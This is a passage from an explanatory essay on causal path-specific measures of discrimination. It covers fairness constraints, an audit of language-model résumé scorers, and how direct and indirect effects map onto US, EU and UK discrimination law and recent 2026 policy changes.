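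A small indirect effect in the training data does not guarantee a small one in the predictions. Two standard prediction programs trained on the altered Adult data made predictions with an indirect effect of about 4 points and were right about 80.5% of the time. An older method, which alters the other attributes until they no longer reveal a person's sex, also reduced the indirect effect in the training data to 5 points. But the programs trained on its output made predictions with an indirect effect of nearly 17 points and were right about 81.4% of the time.

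In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) apply the limit while fitting the model, by choosing the one that fits the data best among those whose effect along the forbidden paths is small enough. At firm C, the effect through the hobby is the bonus for the hobby multiplied by −0.5, the difference between the shares of women and men who have it. With a limit of two percentage points, a program imitating the firm would have to lower that bonus from 0.2 to at most 0.04, but could leave the bonus for degrees at 0.5. In a 2019 follow-up, Nabi and others searched for the probability distribution closest to the observed one among those in which the forbidden effects are zero, and used it to choose fair treatment policies. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) continues this work.

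Both approaches change how a program uses its inputs, whereas Chiappa (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, corrects the inputs themselves. In the aptitude test from the previous section, people with a mechanical hobby scored ten points higher because the questions were about engines. Dropping the score would also discard its information about aptitude. Chiappa's method replaces it with the score the applicant would have had if sex had not influenced it along the unfair path, and keeps the rest. Kilbertus and colleagues had done something similar for linear models, and Chiappa used deep learning to extend the idea to complicated, non-linear ones.

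Correcting an individual's score requires an estimate of what that person would have been like as the other sex. A woman without the hobby should get ten extra points if she would have had it as a man, and none otherwise. At firm C, 80% of women and 30% of men lack the hobby. If people keep their rank, five in eight of the women without the hobby would have had it as men, and the average correction for these women is 6.25 points. If having the hobby as a man is unrelated to having it as a woman, the average is 7 points. The test scores do not show which assumption is right, although the difference here is small.

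*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) suggests avoiding such corrections by inferring the hidden factors that the trait does not affect unfairly and basing predictions only on those. For a case like Berkeley, it forbids the path that goes from the trait to one mediator and then directly to the prediction, but permits every path that goes first to a second mediator, even if it later passes through the first. There is no recanting witness because each arrow leaving the trait begins either only forbidden paths or only permitted ones.

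### An audit of résumé screeners

*PopResume* applies path-specific effects to programs that score résumés. Earlier audits usually changed the name on a résumé, which breaks the normal associations between a person's sex, education and career. *PopResume* instead generated 60,884 fictional applicants who resemble the US population. Sex, race, age, state and education come from a census survey, years of experience from a long-running household study, and names from official statistics. The applicants are aged 18 to 44 and work as nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants or construction labourers. Fixed rules turn each profile into a résumé, so nothing else about the applicant can influence the text.

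Language models then scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for a job in the applicant's occupation. Some received the résumé as text, some as an image, and some as an image with an artificial photograph of the applicant. Five occupations, three formats, two traits (sex and race) and four models for each combination made 120 cases.

The audit splits the total version of the natural indirect effect into a part that runs through education and experience and a part that runs through names and addresses. The size of each part depends on whether the qualifications or the names and addresses change first. *PopResume* calculates each part both ways and takes the average, as Kitagawa did with differences between populations, so the two parts add up to the whole indirect effect. If an applicant's address affects their experience, that influence counts towards the part that runs through names and addresses.

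The researchers counted an effect as present if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. One case can appear in several rows:

| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |
| Direct and indirect effects in opposite directions, with no detectable total effect | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
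| A direct effect although the résumé did not state the trait | 49 of 80 |

GPT-4o-mini's average scores for male and female software developers differed by only 0.03 points, but this difference combined larger effects that mostly cancelled out. Being a man raised the score by 1.6 points through qualifications, lowered it by 0.8 through names and addresses, and lowered it by a further 0.9 directly. Effects can also cancel within one person. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a treatment harms everyone through one route or the other but leaves nobody worse off overall. It also shows that even a randomised trial can give only a range for how many people each route harms.

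Photographs increased the direct effect noticeably in 8 of the 20 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the model InternVL scored male and female construction labourers within 0.1 points of each other without photographs, but scored men 7.2 points higher with photographs.

Most of the other effects are much smaller. With thousands of résumés per occupation, an interval can exclude zero even when the effect is trivial. In one of the 53 cases in the first row, race changed the score by 0.007 points through proxies and 0.006 through qualifications, on a scale of 100. The three counts of six are also uncertain, because they depend on some effects being absent, and the researchers treated an effect as absent whenever its interval included zero. An employer who ranks applicants might still care about a one-point difference, since many applicants could have scores that close. The audit does not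 report how often the effects would change who gets an interview.

The 49 direct effects are the hardest result to interpret. *PopResume* attributes them to models that infer the trait from names or other details and then use it. But a model that never receives the trait cannot have a direct effect once the analysis holds all its inputs fixed, and these résumés depend only on the applicant's name, state, education, experience and age.

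The estimates are not zero because the analysis records the mediators in less detail than the models receive. It sorts first names by whether they are typically male, typically female or neutral, and by the age group they suggest. It sorts surnames into four categories, states into four regions, and education into three levels, with associate's and bachelor's degrees in the same level. If more men than women in some occupation have a bachelor's degree, and the model rewards it, the analysis will count part of education's legitimate influence as direct discrimination. In the same way, it will count a preference for certain names or states within a category as direct discrimination, although that influence belongs with the proxies.

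Finer categories would create a different problem, because each would contain fewer résumés. Few men have names typical of women, so the records already contain little evidence of how a model would score a man's résumé with such a name. This may explain why some of the estimates are so imprecise. One direct effect for nurses, for instance, could be anything from 3.7 points against men to 2.1 points in their favour. The audit's most useful finding may therefore be the simple one about photographs, which does not depend on how anyone classified the names.

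### Removing chosen paths from generated text

Okanović and colleagues extend the same ideas from scores to generated stories. Suppose an analyst needs fictional applicants to test an employment service, and asks a language model to describe a 40-year-old woman's education, job and salary. The analyst may not want sex to affect the salary directly, but may accept a difference that comes from education. Each detail in the story is an outcome that may also affect the next detail, so the analyst has to control several decisions at once.

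Their system chooses the story's details instead of leaving them to the language model. It identifies the variables in the request, uses survey data to estimate how they are distributed in a real population, and gets a causal diagram from a library or another language model. The user then chooses which effects to remove and which explaining variables to exempt. The system adjusts the survey data accordingly, draws one complete set of details from the adjusted data, and instructs the language model to write a story containing them.

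The researchers tested the system with four language models on three US surveys, covering drug use, health and employment, and on an artificial population whose true effects they knew. One of the four language models, Qwen3.8-27B, also read all the stories and extracted the details. The figures below are average sizes in percentage points, first for a variable in the middle of the causal order, such as income or employment, and then for the last one, such as diabetes or salary:

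| Effect removed | Middle variable, before → after | Last variable, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.6 → 0.8 | 6.8 → 1.3 |
| Indirect | 3.3 → 1.0 | 2.6 → 1.0 |
| Spurious | 0.8 → 0.1 | 3.0 → 0.1 |
| All three (observed gap) | 8.7 → 0.6 | 6.6 → 0.5 |

The chosen effect shrank in 169 of 176 comparisons, and in the other seven it started below 0.8 points. When the researchers removed all three effects, each became small, so the gap did not close merely because large effects cancelled out.

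These results come from removing every path of a given type. The researchers tested path-by-path removal only on the artificial population, with education exempt and a salary below $50,000 as the outcome. Removing everything that was not exempt reduced the gap between women and men from 9.3 points to about 4.2, which is roughly what one would expect education to contribute. Removing only the indirect paths that bypass education was less successful. In this population, women are less likely than equally educated men to work full time, which lowers their salaries. That path was not exempt, so the indirect effect should have fallen, but it rose from 7.0 points to 7.3. Removing the direct effect, which was also not exempt, left 2.3 of its 6.7 points.

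The system was also tested on the reverse task, in which the model was given a person's age, education, job and salary and asked for the person's sex. On this task, the indirect effect fell only slightly, to 6.3 points, and the direct effect fell to 1.2. So there is good evidence that the system can remove whole categories of effect, but only weak evidence that it can remove some indirect paths and keep others.

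The user also needs a roughly correct diagram and survey data that represent the right population. The system controls only the details it samples, so a story can give a woman the same salary as a man and still describe her in stereotypes.

### The case against path constraints

Nilforoshan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, dispute the assumption that removing a forbidden effect improves decisions. They call a policy path-specifically fair if the average decision would stay the same when each person's group changed along the forbidden paths alone. They argue that policies meeting such constraints are typically Pareto dominated, meaning there is another policy that everyone who shares certain broad aims would prefer. For example, a university's staff might disagree about how to balance well-prepared students against a diverse class, yet all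 prefer the same alternative to the constrained policy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A firm has 100 posts, and 100 men and 100 women apply. The firm knows only each applicant's sex and whether they have the mechanical hobby, which 70 of the men and 20 of the women do. Applicants with the hobby have a 60% chance of doing the job well, and the others have a 50% chance. If the path through the hobby is forbidden, the firm has to ignore the hobby. If it then hires 50 men and 50 women at random, it can expect 28.5 of the men and 26 of the women to do well, a total of 54.5.

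Suppose the firm gives preference to people with the hobby, but separately for each sex. It hires 49 men, all with the hobby, and 51 women, of whom 20 have the hobby and 31 do not. It can expect 29.4 of these men and 27.5 of these women to do well, a total of 56.9. The firm gets more good workers and employs more women than under the first policy, so a manager who cares about either aim, or both in any proportion, will prefer the second. According to Nilforoshan and colleagues, efficient policies in general set a separate threshold for each group.

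A defender of path constraints can answer that "everyone" here does not include the applicants. Under the first policy, half of the women without the hobby get a job. Under the second, 31 out of 80 do, and no man without the hobby gets one. These people may object to losing a job over a pastime that makes so little difference to their work, even if the total number of women hired has gone up. The argument about dominance counts only aims that concern the workforce as a whole, so someone who thinks each applicant has a claim to be judged on relevant grounds need not accept it.

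The better policy also deliberately treats men and women differently. It hires every woman who has the hobby but only 70% of the men who have it, which is an effect along the direct path. An employer who may not set separate standards for men and women cannot adopt this policy, so the relevant comparison is between policies the employer could use. Forbidding both paths may still have a downside, but it would be smaller than the example suggests.

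How much the firm loses under a constraint depends on how well the forbidden variable predicts performance. The firm would lose nothing by ignoring a hobby that predicted nothing. If the hobby predicted performance well, as in a bicycle repair shop, the auditor was probably wrong to call it a proxy. The objection is most serious for variables that are slightly informative and very unequally distributed. For these, a limit above zero, like the one Nabi and Shpitser use, lets the employer keep some of the benefit of using the variable.

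I find the objection persuasive against using a path constraint to get a more diverse or more capable workforce, since there are better ways to get both. It does not count against measuring path-specific effects. An employer who follows the advice of Nilforoshan and colleagues and sets separate thresholds still needs to know why men and women with the same prospects had been getting different results.

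## How far the two effects match the law of discrimination

Researchers often treat the natural direct effect as a measure of disparate treatment and the natural indirect effect as a measure of disparate impact. Binkyte and colleagues similarly match the two effects to direct and indirect discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim also connect disparate treatment to the direct path, but they limit disparate impact to the part of a gap that business necessity does not excuse. *PopResume* follows them by splitting the indirect effect into permissible and impermissible parts.

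The natural direct effect matches the law of direct discrimination fairly closely. The match is much looser for indirect discrimination, because courts examine how an employer's practice affects two groups, whereas the natural indirect effect measures how the trait affects an applicant.

### Changing one thing at a time

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender violates Title VII. The Court used the but-for test, which involves changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. If a man and a woman are both attracted to men and differ only in sex, and their employer fires only the man, his sex is a but-for cause of his dismissal.

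The majority's comparison almost exactly matches Pearl's definition of the natural direct effect for one person, with attraction to men as the mediator that stays fixed. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the comparison also changes the employee's sexual orientation, because a woman attracted to men is heterosexual. If we hold orientation fixed instead, we compare a gay man with a gay woman, and an employer who fires both has treated them alike. The natural direct effect is therefore nonzero in the majority's model and zero in Alito's. The definition works with either mediator, so the judges had to choose between them on legal grounds.

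The result of the but-for test also depends on what is held fixed. A woman who lost a job because of a height rule would probably have been taller as a man, so her sex is a but-for cause in the sense of a total effect. Courts nevertheless treat such rules under disparate impact, which amounts to holding her height fixed, as the judges in *Carson* held everything fixed except the trait.

Title VII protects individuals. The *Bostock* majority explained that an employer who fires a woman for being insufficiently feminine and a man for being insufficiently masculine discriminates against both of them, even if it treats men and women equally as groups. An employer therefore cannot defend itself by showing that the average direct effect is zero.

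A large average effect does not prove an individual claim either. The employer in the running example hires 36% of women and would hire 50% of them if it treated them as men. If it never favours a woman over an identical man, then 14 of every 64 women it rejects, or 22%, lost the job because of their sex. Among qualified women the figure is exactly half, since the employer rejects 40% of them and would reject 20% if it treated them as men. A claimant in a civil case usually has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true, so even a qualified woman who had only these statistics would narrowly fail.

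American law makes it somewhat easier for a rejected applicant to prove her case. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once the government proves a general pattern of discrimination, the employer has to show a lawful reason for turning down each individual. In 1991 Congress added a less demanding test, under which an employer violates Title VII if sex was a "motivating factor" in a decision, even when other factors also motivated it. If an employer marked a woman down because of her sex but would have rejected her anyway, her individual direct effect is zero. She still has a claim under this test, although the employer can avoid paying damages or hiring her by proving that it would have made the same decision.

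### Intent and lawful exceptions

The natural direct effect measures whether sex made a difference to a decision, regardless of the employer's intent. American courts require a discriminatory motive for disparate treatment, but *Teamsters* allows them to infer it from differences in treatment. A well-estimated direct effect can support that inference.

Intent can also exist without a direct effect. Massachusetts used to give veterans priority for civil service jobs, and over 98% of its veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court upheld the preference because it found no evidence that the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, rather than in spite of it. If the legislature had wanted to exclude women, the preference would have been intentional discrimination, even though the officials who applied it did not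 consider anyone's sex.

Changing an applicant's sex in a model of those officials' decisions would not reveal such a motive. We would have to model the legislature's decision and ask whether it would have adopted the same preference if most veterans had been women. That question involves changing the composition of a group, and the natural direct effect has no term for such a change.

A direct effect can also be lawful. Binkyte and colleagues write that discrimination along the direct path can never be justified, but Title VII lets employers select by sex, religion or national origin where this is a "bona fide occupational qualification". It makes no such exception for race. The European Union and the United Kingdom also have exceptions for occupational requirements, and British law allows employers to justify direct age discrimination.

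In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that affected women's hiring directly and struck down one that affected it indirectly, the opposite of what a simple reading of the two effects would suggest. Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5′2″ tall and to weigh at least 120 pounds, which excluded about 41% of women and under 1% of men. The state also barred women from jobs guarding inmates at close quarters in its maximum-security prisons for men. The Court struck down the height and weight rule because the state had offered no evidence linking height and weight to the strength the job needed. It upheld the ban on women in the close-quarters jobs as an occupational qualification because the prisons were so violent.

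### Criteria that stand in for the trait

Until 1990 it was unclear in Britain whether a neutral-sounding criterion could amount to direct discrimination. Eastleigh Borough Council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she swam free and he paid 75p. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords held by three votes to two that this was direct discrimination, because Mr James would have swum free but for his sex.

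If we use pensionable status as the mediator, the natural direct effect is zero, since the council charged everyone of the same status the same amount. If we record only age, the direct effect at 61 is the whole difference between paying and not paying. The ruling implies that a decision based on a mediator can still be direct discrimination if the mediator is defined partly by the trait.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Dekker* (1990), where a Dutch training centre had refused to hire a pregnant woman. Most female applicants are not pregnant, so pregnancy does not coincide with being a woman in the way that pension age coincided with sex for people of 61. The Court still found direct discrimination, reasoning that employers can refuse only women for this reason. It made no difference that no men had applied for the job, so an auditor could not have calculated a hiring gap between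 men and women.

The US Supreme Court had taken the opposite view in *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), reasoning that a benefits plan that excluded pregnancy divided pregnant women from everyone else, including other women. In effect, the Court held pregnancy fixed and found no direct effect of sex. Congress overrode the decision two years later.

European law can also recognise discrimination where changing the claimant's own trait would not change how she was treated. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had installed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, and at no more than 1.7 metres elsewhere. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district, was not Roma, and her meter would have been just as high if she had been. The Court of Justice held that she could still complain, because she suffered from a measure that targeted or burdened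 the Roma residents around her. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the discrimination was direct or indirect.

### What disparate impact compares

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Black employees who sued did not have to show why fewer Black people had finished high school. Duke Power required a diploma or a passing score on standard tests for its better jobs. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had completed high school. The Supreme Court held that such requirements violate Title VII if they exclude more Black people and are not related to job performance, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

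The Court did mention segregated schools, which make it likely that race affected education. But the claim would have been the same if the association had arisen in some other way, because the relevant cause was the requirement. We can write the impact of a practice as a difference between two gaps:

impact of a practice = gap with the practice − gap without it.

To calculate the natural direct effect, we change the hiring equation f_Y and leave every applicant's sex or race as it is. For the natural indirect effect, we keep f_Y and change the trait that shaped the applicants' qualifications.

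The two calculations disagree when the association is spurious. In the earlier example of a firm that recruits in two cities, fewer of the women lived in the city whose applicants the firm preferred. The gap is −0.27 with this preference and −0.24 without it, so the preference has an impact of −0.03, but the natural indirect effect through the city is zero. Three points might be too few for a successful claim. But in Zhang and Bareinboim's simulated lawsuit, a higher-education requirement excluded every religious believer and no one else, which would be an extreme case of disparate impact, and both natural effects were still about zero. Binkyte and colleagues argue that spurious effects should not count as discrimination, but the law does not generally exclude them.

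In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a Core Skills Assessment to become eligible for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. Nobody could explain either gap. The Court of Appeal had required the claimants to show why the test disadvantaged them, but the UK Supreme Court disagreed. Lady Hale wrote that direct discrimination requires a causal link between the characteristic and the treatment, whereas indirect discrimination requires one between the practice and the disadvantage.

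The Home Office could still defeat an individual claim by showing that the candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing or arriving late. But a natural indirect effect would have been little use to either side, because it requires a causal account of how ethnicity or age influences test scores, and nobody had one.

The same judgment dealt with Mr Naeem, a Muslim prison chaplain whose pay depended on his length of service. The Prison Service had employed no Muslim chaplains before 2002 because it believed there were too few Muslim prisoners to need them, so Muslim chaplains had shorter service on average. The Court accepted that the pay scale put Muslims at a disadvantage, whether or not the earlier policy was wrong. Naeem lost because the Prison Service could justify the scale, which it was already replacing.

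### Measuring the gap

American agencies have traditionally screened for disparate impact with the four-fifths rule, from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* of 1978. Under this rule, agencies regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. In the running example, women's selection rate is 0.36/0.60 = 60% of men's, so the employer would fail the test.

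The rule uses a ratio of observed rates, so it can treat firms with the same natural effects differently. Firm A selected for degrees and Firm B for a mechanical hobby, and each had a natural indirect effect of −0.10. Firm A hired 40% of women and 50% of men, a ratio of exactly 80%, and would pass. Firm B hired 24% of women and 34% of men, a ratio of 71%, and would fail. This result is sensible only by accident, because the rule takes no account of what the firms were selecting for. It is a rule of thumb, and courts also consider whether a gap is too large to be due to chance.

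An employer may also be liable when there is no overall gap against the protected group. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test that the state used as the first step towards promotion. The state then favoured Black candidates among those who had passed, and promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court held that the final promotion rates did not excuse the test, because Title VII protects the individuals the test eliminated.

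Firm C resembles Connecticut because women's better education offset their disadvantage from the hobby criterion, leaving a natural indirect effect of zero. *Teal* concerned a pass mark rather than a bonus, but its reasoning suggests that the firm's female applicants could challenge the hobby criterion on its own. A path-specific effect matches this kind of claim more closely than the natural indirect effect does.

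The law does not measure discrimination by the observed gap either. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), an Alaskan salmon company employed mostly nonwhite workers in its canneries and mostly white workers in its better jobs. The Supreme Court held that this contrast was not enough to make a case of disparate impact, and that the workers had to identify the specific practice responsible. It repeated the requirement in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), which allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but required "robust causality" so that defendants would not be liable for disparities they did not create.

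Plečko and Bareinboim cite *Inclusive Communities* as a reason to use causal methods in court. They are right that a raw disparity is not enough, but claimants have to prove that the practice caused the disparity. If claimants also had to prove that the disparity began inside the company, the plaintiffs in *Griggs* would have lost, because the disparity there began in North Carolina's schools, which Duke Power did not run.

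### Who has to justify a mediator

A claimant does not have to show that a mediator is a proxy. Once she has shown the impact of a practice, the employer has to justify it. The stages are similar on both sides of the Atlantic:

| | Title VII | European Union and United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant shows | a particular practice that causes a disparate impact | a rule or practice that puts her group at a particular disadvantage |
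| The employer shows | that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim |
| The claimant can still win by showing | that the employer refuses an alternative with less impact | (no separate stage, since courts consider alternatives when they assess proportionality) |

The burden of proof in direct discrimination differs more between jurisdictions. In the EU and the UK, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the burden shifts to the employer. In an ordinary American disparate-treatment case, the employer only has to offer a lawful reason, and the claimant then has to persuade the court that it was not the real reason.

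Justification resembles sorting mediators into explaining and proxy variables, but courts judge a practice rather than a variable. They can accept that a degree is relevant and still reject the weight an employer gives it. The European standard comes from *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a case about a German department store that kept most part-time staff, who were mainly women, out of its pension scheme. The store had to show that the exclusion met a real business need and was appropriate and necessary to meet it. Under such a test, firm A could justify adding 0.3 to a graduate's chance of a job but not the 0.5 it added. An American claimant could make the same argument by proposing an increase of 0.3 as the alternative practice.

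A practice is hard to identify in an opaque system. Title VII lets a claimant treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. This rule might apply to a program that combines hundreds of inputs. The Court of Justice gave claimants similar help in *Danfoss* (1989), where men earned 6.85% more than women on average and employees could not see how the company calculated their pay. The Court held that the employer then had to prove that its pay system was not discriminatory.

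### American law in late 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* reports that the order directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". In September 2025, the EEOC told its investigators to close every pending charge based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025).

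Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII in 1991, and the order could not repeal the statute, so the administration has reinterpreted it. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which advises the EEOC that its guidelines are unconstitutional. According to the opinion, disparate impact should serve only to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, and employers should be liable only where the circumstances strongly suggest such discrimination.

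The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion lowers the standard of business necessity so that a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. It presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements are job related. That presumption is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court rejected a high-school requirement because it was not significantly related to performance. Under the opinion's standard, nearly every mediator becomes an explaining variable. The opinion also requires a claimant's alternative to be "equally effective", words it adds to the statute in brackets. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) describes the alternative as one that meets the employer's needs.

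The opinion's main argument is that the fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), where New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The concern is greater if, as Heriot (2020) argues in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, almost every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group.

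The argument has some force against employers who reduce an indirect effect by adjusting results by race, which creates a direct effect. It has much less force against an employer who stops rewarding an irrelevant hobby for everyone. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the existing law along these lines in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows writes that the legal test for any screening device, including an AI system, is whether it measures what the job requires.

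The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The Supreme Court may soon address a related question. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that the Court agreed on 19 October 2026 to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Maryland. Under the district's current policy, pupils from richer schools need higher test scores to enter an admissions lottery. A group of parents contends that the district designed its policies to admit fewer Asian American children.

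The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American applicants were still admitted at higher rates than applicants as a whole. This comparison uses the observed gap between groups, but a policy's effect is the difference between admissions with and without it. A policy that cut a group's success rate from 40% to 30% would harm that group even if everyone else's rate were 20%. The Court will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the ruling could affect employment law.

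Federal agencies are already withdrawing guidance on disparate impact. The EEOC voted on 28 October 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, in which it had warned employers about the racial impact of excluding people with a record. It also plans to rescind the *Uniform Guidelines*, the source of the four-fifths rule. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations.

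A rejected applicant can still sue under Title VII, because the Justice Department's June opinion does not change the statute or end private claims under it (Zheliabovskii 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*). Judges do not have to follow the opinion, although its arguments may persuade some of them.

The change matters more for schools, transport and other services that receive federal money, which Title VI of the same Act covers. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI, so enforcement depends on the agencies. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*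 (2026), as did the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact regulations. Deleting them would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*, which rests on the Fair Housing Act itself. Cooley reports that the regulator of national banks has removed disparate impact from its guidance for examiners, so lenders face less pressure than before. At a lender like those in the New York mortgage data, race could therefore have a large indirect effect without a federal bank examiner raising it.

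Some state and city laws also recognise disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate Impact Liability* lists New York City's Human Rights Law, along with new Illinois legislation aimed at unlawful bias. The Illinois law, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating, or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. The legislature has thus already classified one mediator, zip code, so a court or an auditor does not have to.

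In the EU and the UK, indirect discrimination remains a wrong in its own right, and a claimant does not need evidence of a hidden motive. Suppose a company uses the same program, which rewards a hobby, in Dublin, Chicago and Houston, and its natural indirect effect is identical in all three cities. A woman rejected in Dublin can require the company to justify the hobby as an appropriate and necessary criterion. In Chicago she can rely on Illinois law as well as Title VII. In Houston she could still sue under Title VII, but probably without help from the EEOC, and the company could cite the Justice Department's opinion to argue that a criterion only has to be helpful.

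## What it means to change a person's race or sex in a model

Every formula for the two natural effects involves changing an applicant's sex from x0 to x1, or back, and calculating the result. In a model this means replacing one value in an equation, but it is less clear what the replacement represents. It could mean that a woman who was turned down for a job had been conceived as a boy, or only that she had put a man's name on the application form, and her chances could differ between the two cases. Some statisticians doubt that "what if she had been a man?" has a definite answer, and some philosophers and lawyers think the usual answer rests on a misunderstanding of what sex and race are.

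### Causes and possible treatments

In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the statistician Paul Holland (1986) argued that something can be a cause only if it could in principle be a treatment in an experiment, even one that nobody would carry out for practical or ethical reasons. A pupil's schooling can therefore be a cause of her test results, because she could have had different schooling, but Holland thought her race or gender could not, because he regarded these as attributes, which change only if the person becomes someone else. "She did well because her teacher coached her" implies that she would have done worse without the coaching, whereas "She did well because she is a woman" means, on his reading, only that women tend to do better than men. Holland and his colleague Donald Rubin summed up the rule as "no causation without manipulation", a motto that the legal scholar Jim Greiner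 discusses in *Causation and Manipulation*.

The rule would exclude both natural effects as Pearl defined them, because each contains a term such as M(x1), the qualifications that a particular man would have had as a woman. Critics of cross-world independence object that nobody can observe this value together with others, but on Holland's view the value does not exist.

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects the rule. In his view, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, as height and hormone levels respond to sex, and experiments are only a convenient way to find this out. His main example is obesity. Two epidemiologists had argued that its effect on lifespan is undefined, because diet and exercise could affect lifespan differently even if they led to the same weight. Pearl answers that the effect refers to a minimal, hypothetical change in obesity itself,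 however that change comes about. Similarly, we talk about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy a ride is without saying whether someone added air or the tyre warmed up.

In *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, Pearl (2019) adds that such an effect limits what real treatments can achieve. If cholesterol had no effect on lifespan, no diet could prolong life by lowering cholesterol. He also argues that researchers can test such claims indirectly, much as astronomers discovered Neptune from its effect on Uranus's orbit.

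These arguments suit cholesterol better than race. A diet may work by changing cholesterol, but no employment policy works by changing anyone's race or sex, so the effect of the trait doesn't limit what such a policy can achieve. Indirect tests also leave part of the claim untested. In the running example, an auditor would predict that blind hiring raises women's hiring rate from 0.36 to 0.50, and the employer could try it. A rise to 0.50 would confirm how the employer treats men with the same qualifications as these women, but not that being women had lowered their qualifications. The rate would rise by the same amount if the employer had recruited most of the women from a town with poor schools.

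In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), the philosopher Naftali Weinberger argues that the difficulty with race is often that there are too many possible interventions. We could imagine changing a person's appearance, how other people see her, or whether she lives in a society with racial disparities, and each change would have its own effects. Even an experiment that altered a fetus's genes would answer the wrong question for most complaints. A job candidate rejected last week is not asking whether she would have got the job after a whole life as a member of another race, since with a different life she might never have applied.

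### Changing what the employer sees

Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the decision-maker's perception of the trait, which an experimenter can change without changing the applicant's past. They treat everything settled before the decision-maker first perceived the person's race as background, while anything later may respond to that perception. This gives a reason for the earlier rule against using mediators that the firm helped to produce, such as interview scores. Gaebler and colleagues defined race in the same way when they studied prosecutors.

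With P for perceived sex, the hiring equation becomes Y = f_Y(P, M, U_Y). For the men who applied, the direct effect of being seen as a woman is

E[Y(P = woman, M) | men] − E[Y | men] = 0.44 − 0.60 = −0.16.

Here M is just the qualifications these men have. For the women who applied, being seen as men would raise the hiring rate from 0.36 to 0.50. Neither calculation requires anyone to have lived as the other sex, so this version of the direct effect satisfies Holland's rule. It also does not need cross-world independence, as long as an experimenter can change P on its own.

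The indirect effect cannot be defined by replacing race with perceived race throughout the hiring diagram. As Weinberger points out, this employer's perception of an applicant did not affect her present qualifications. One could add the perceptions of teachers and earlier employers, but each would be a separate cause that acted at a different time.

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", a collection of elements, only some of which researchers can change. On this view, an experimenter who changes the neighbourhood on an application may be changing part of the applicant's race, although a hiring diagram would usually treat neighbourhood as a mediator. The line between direct and indirect effects would then separate some parts of race from others.

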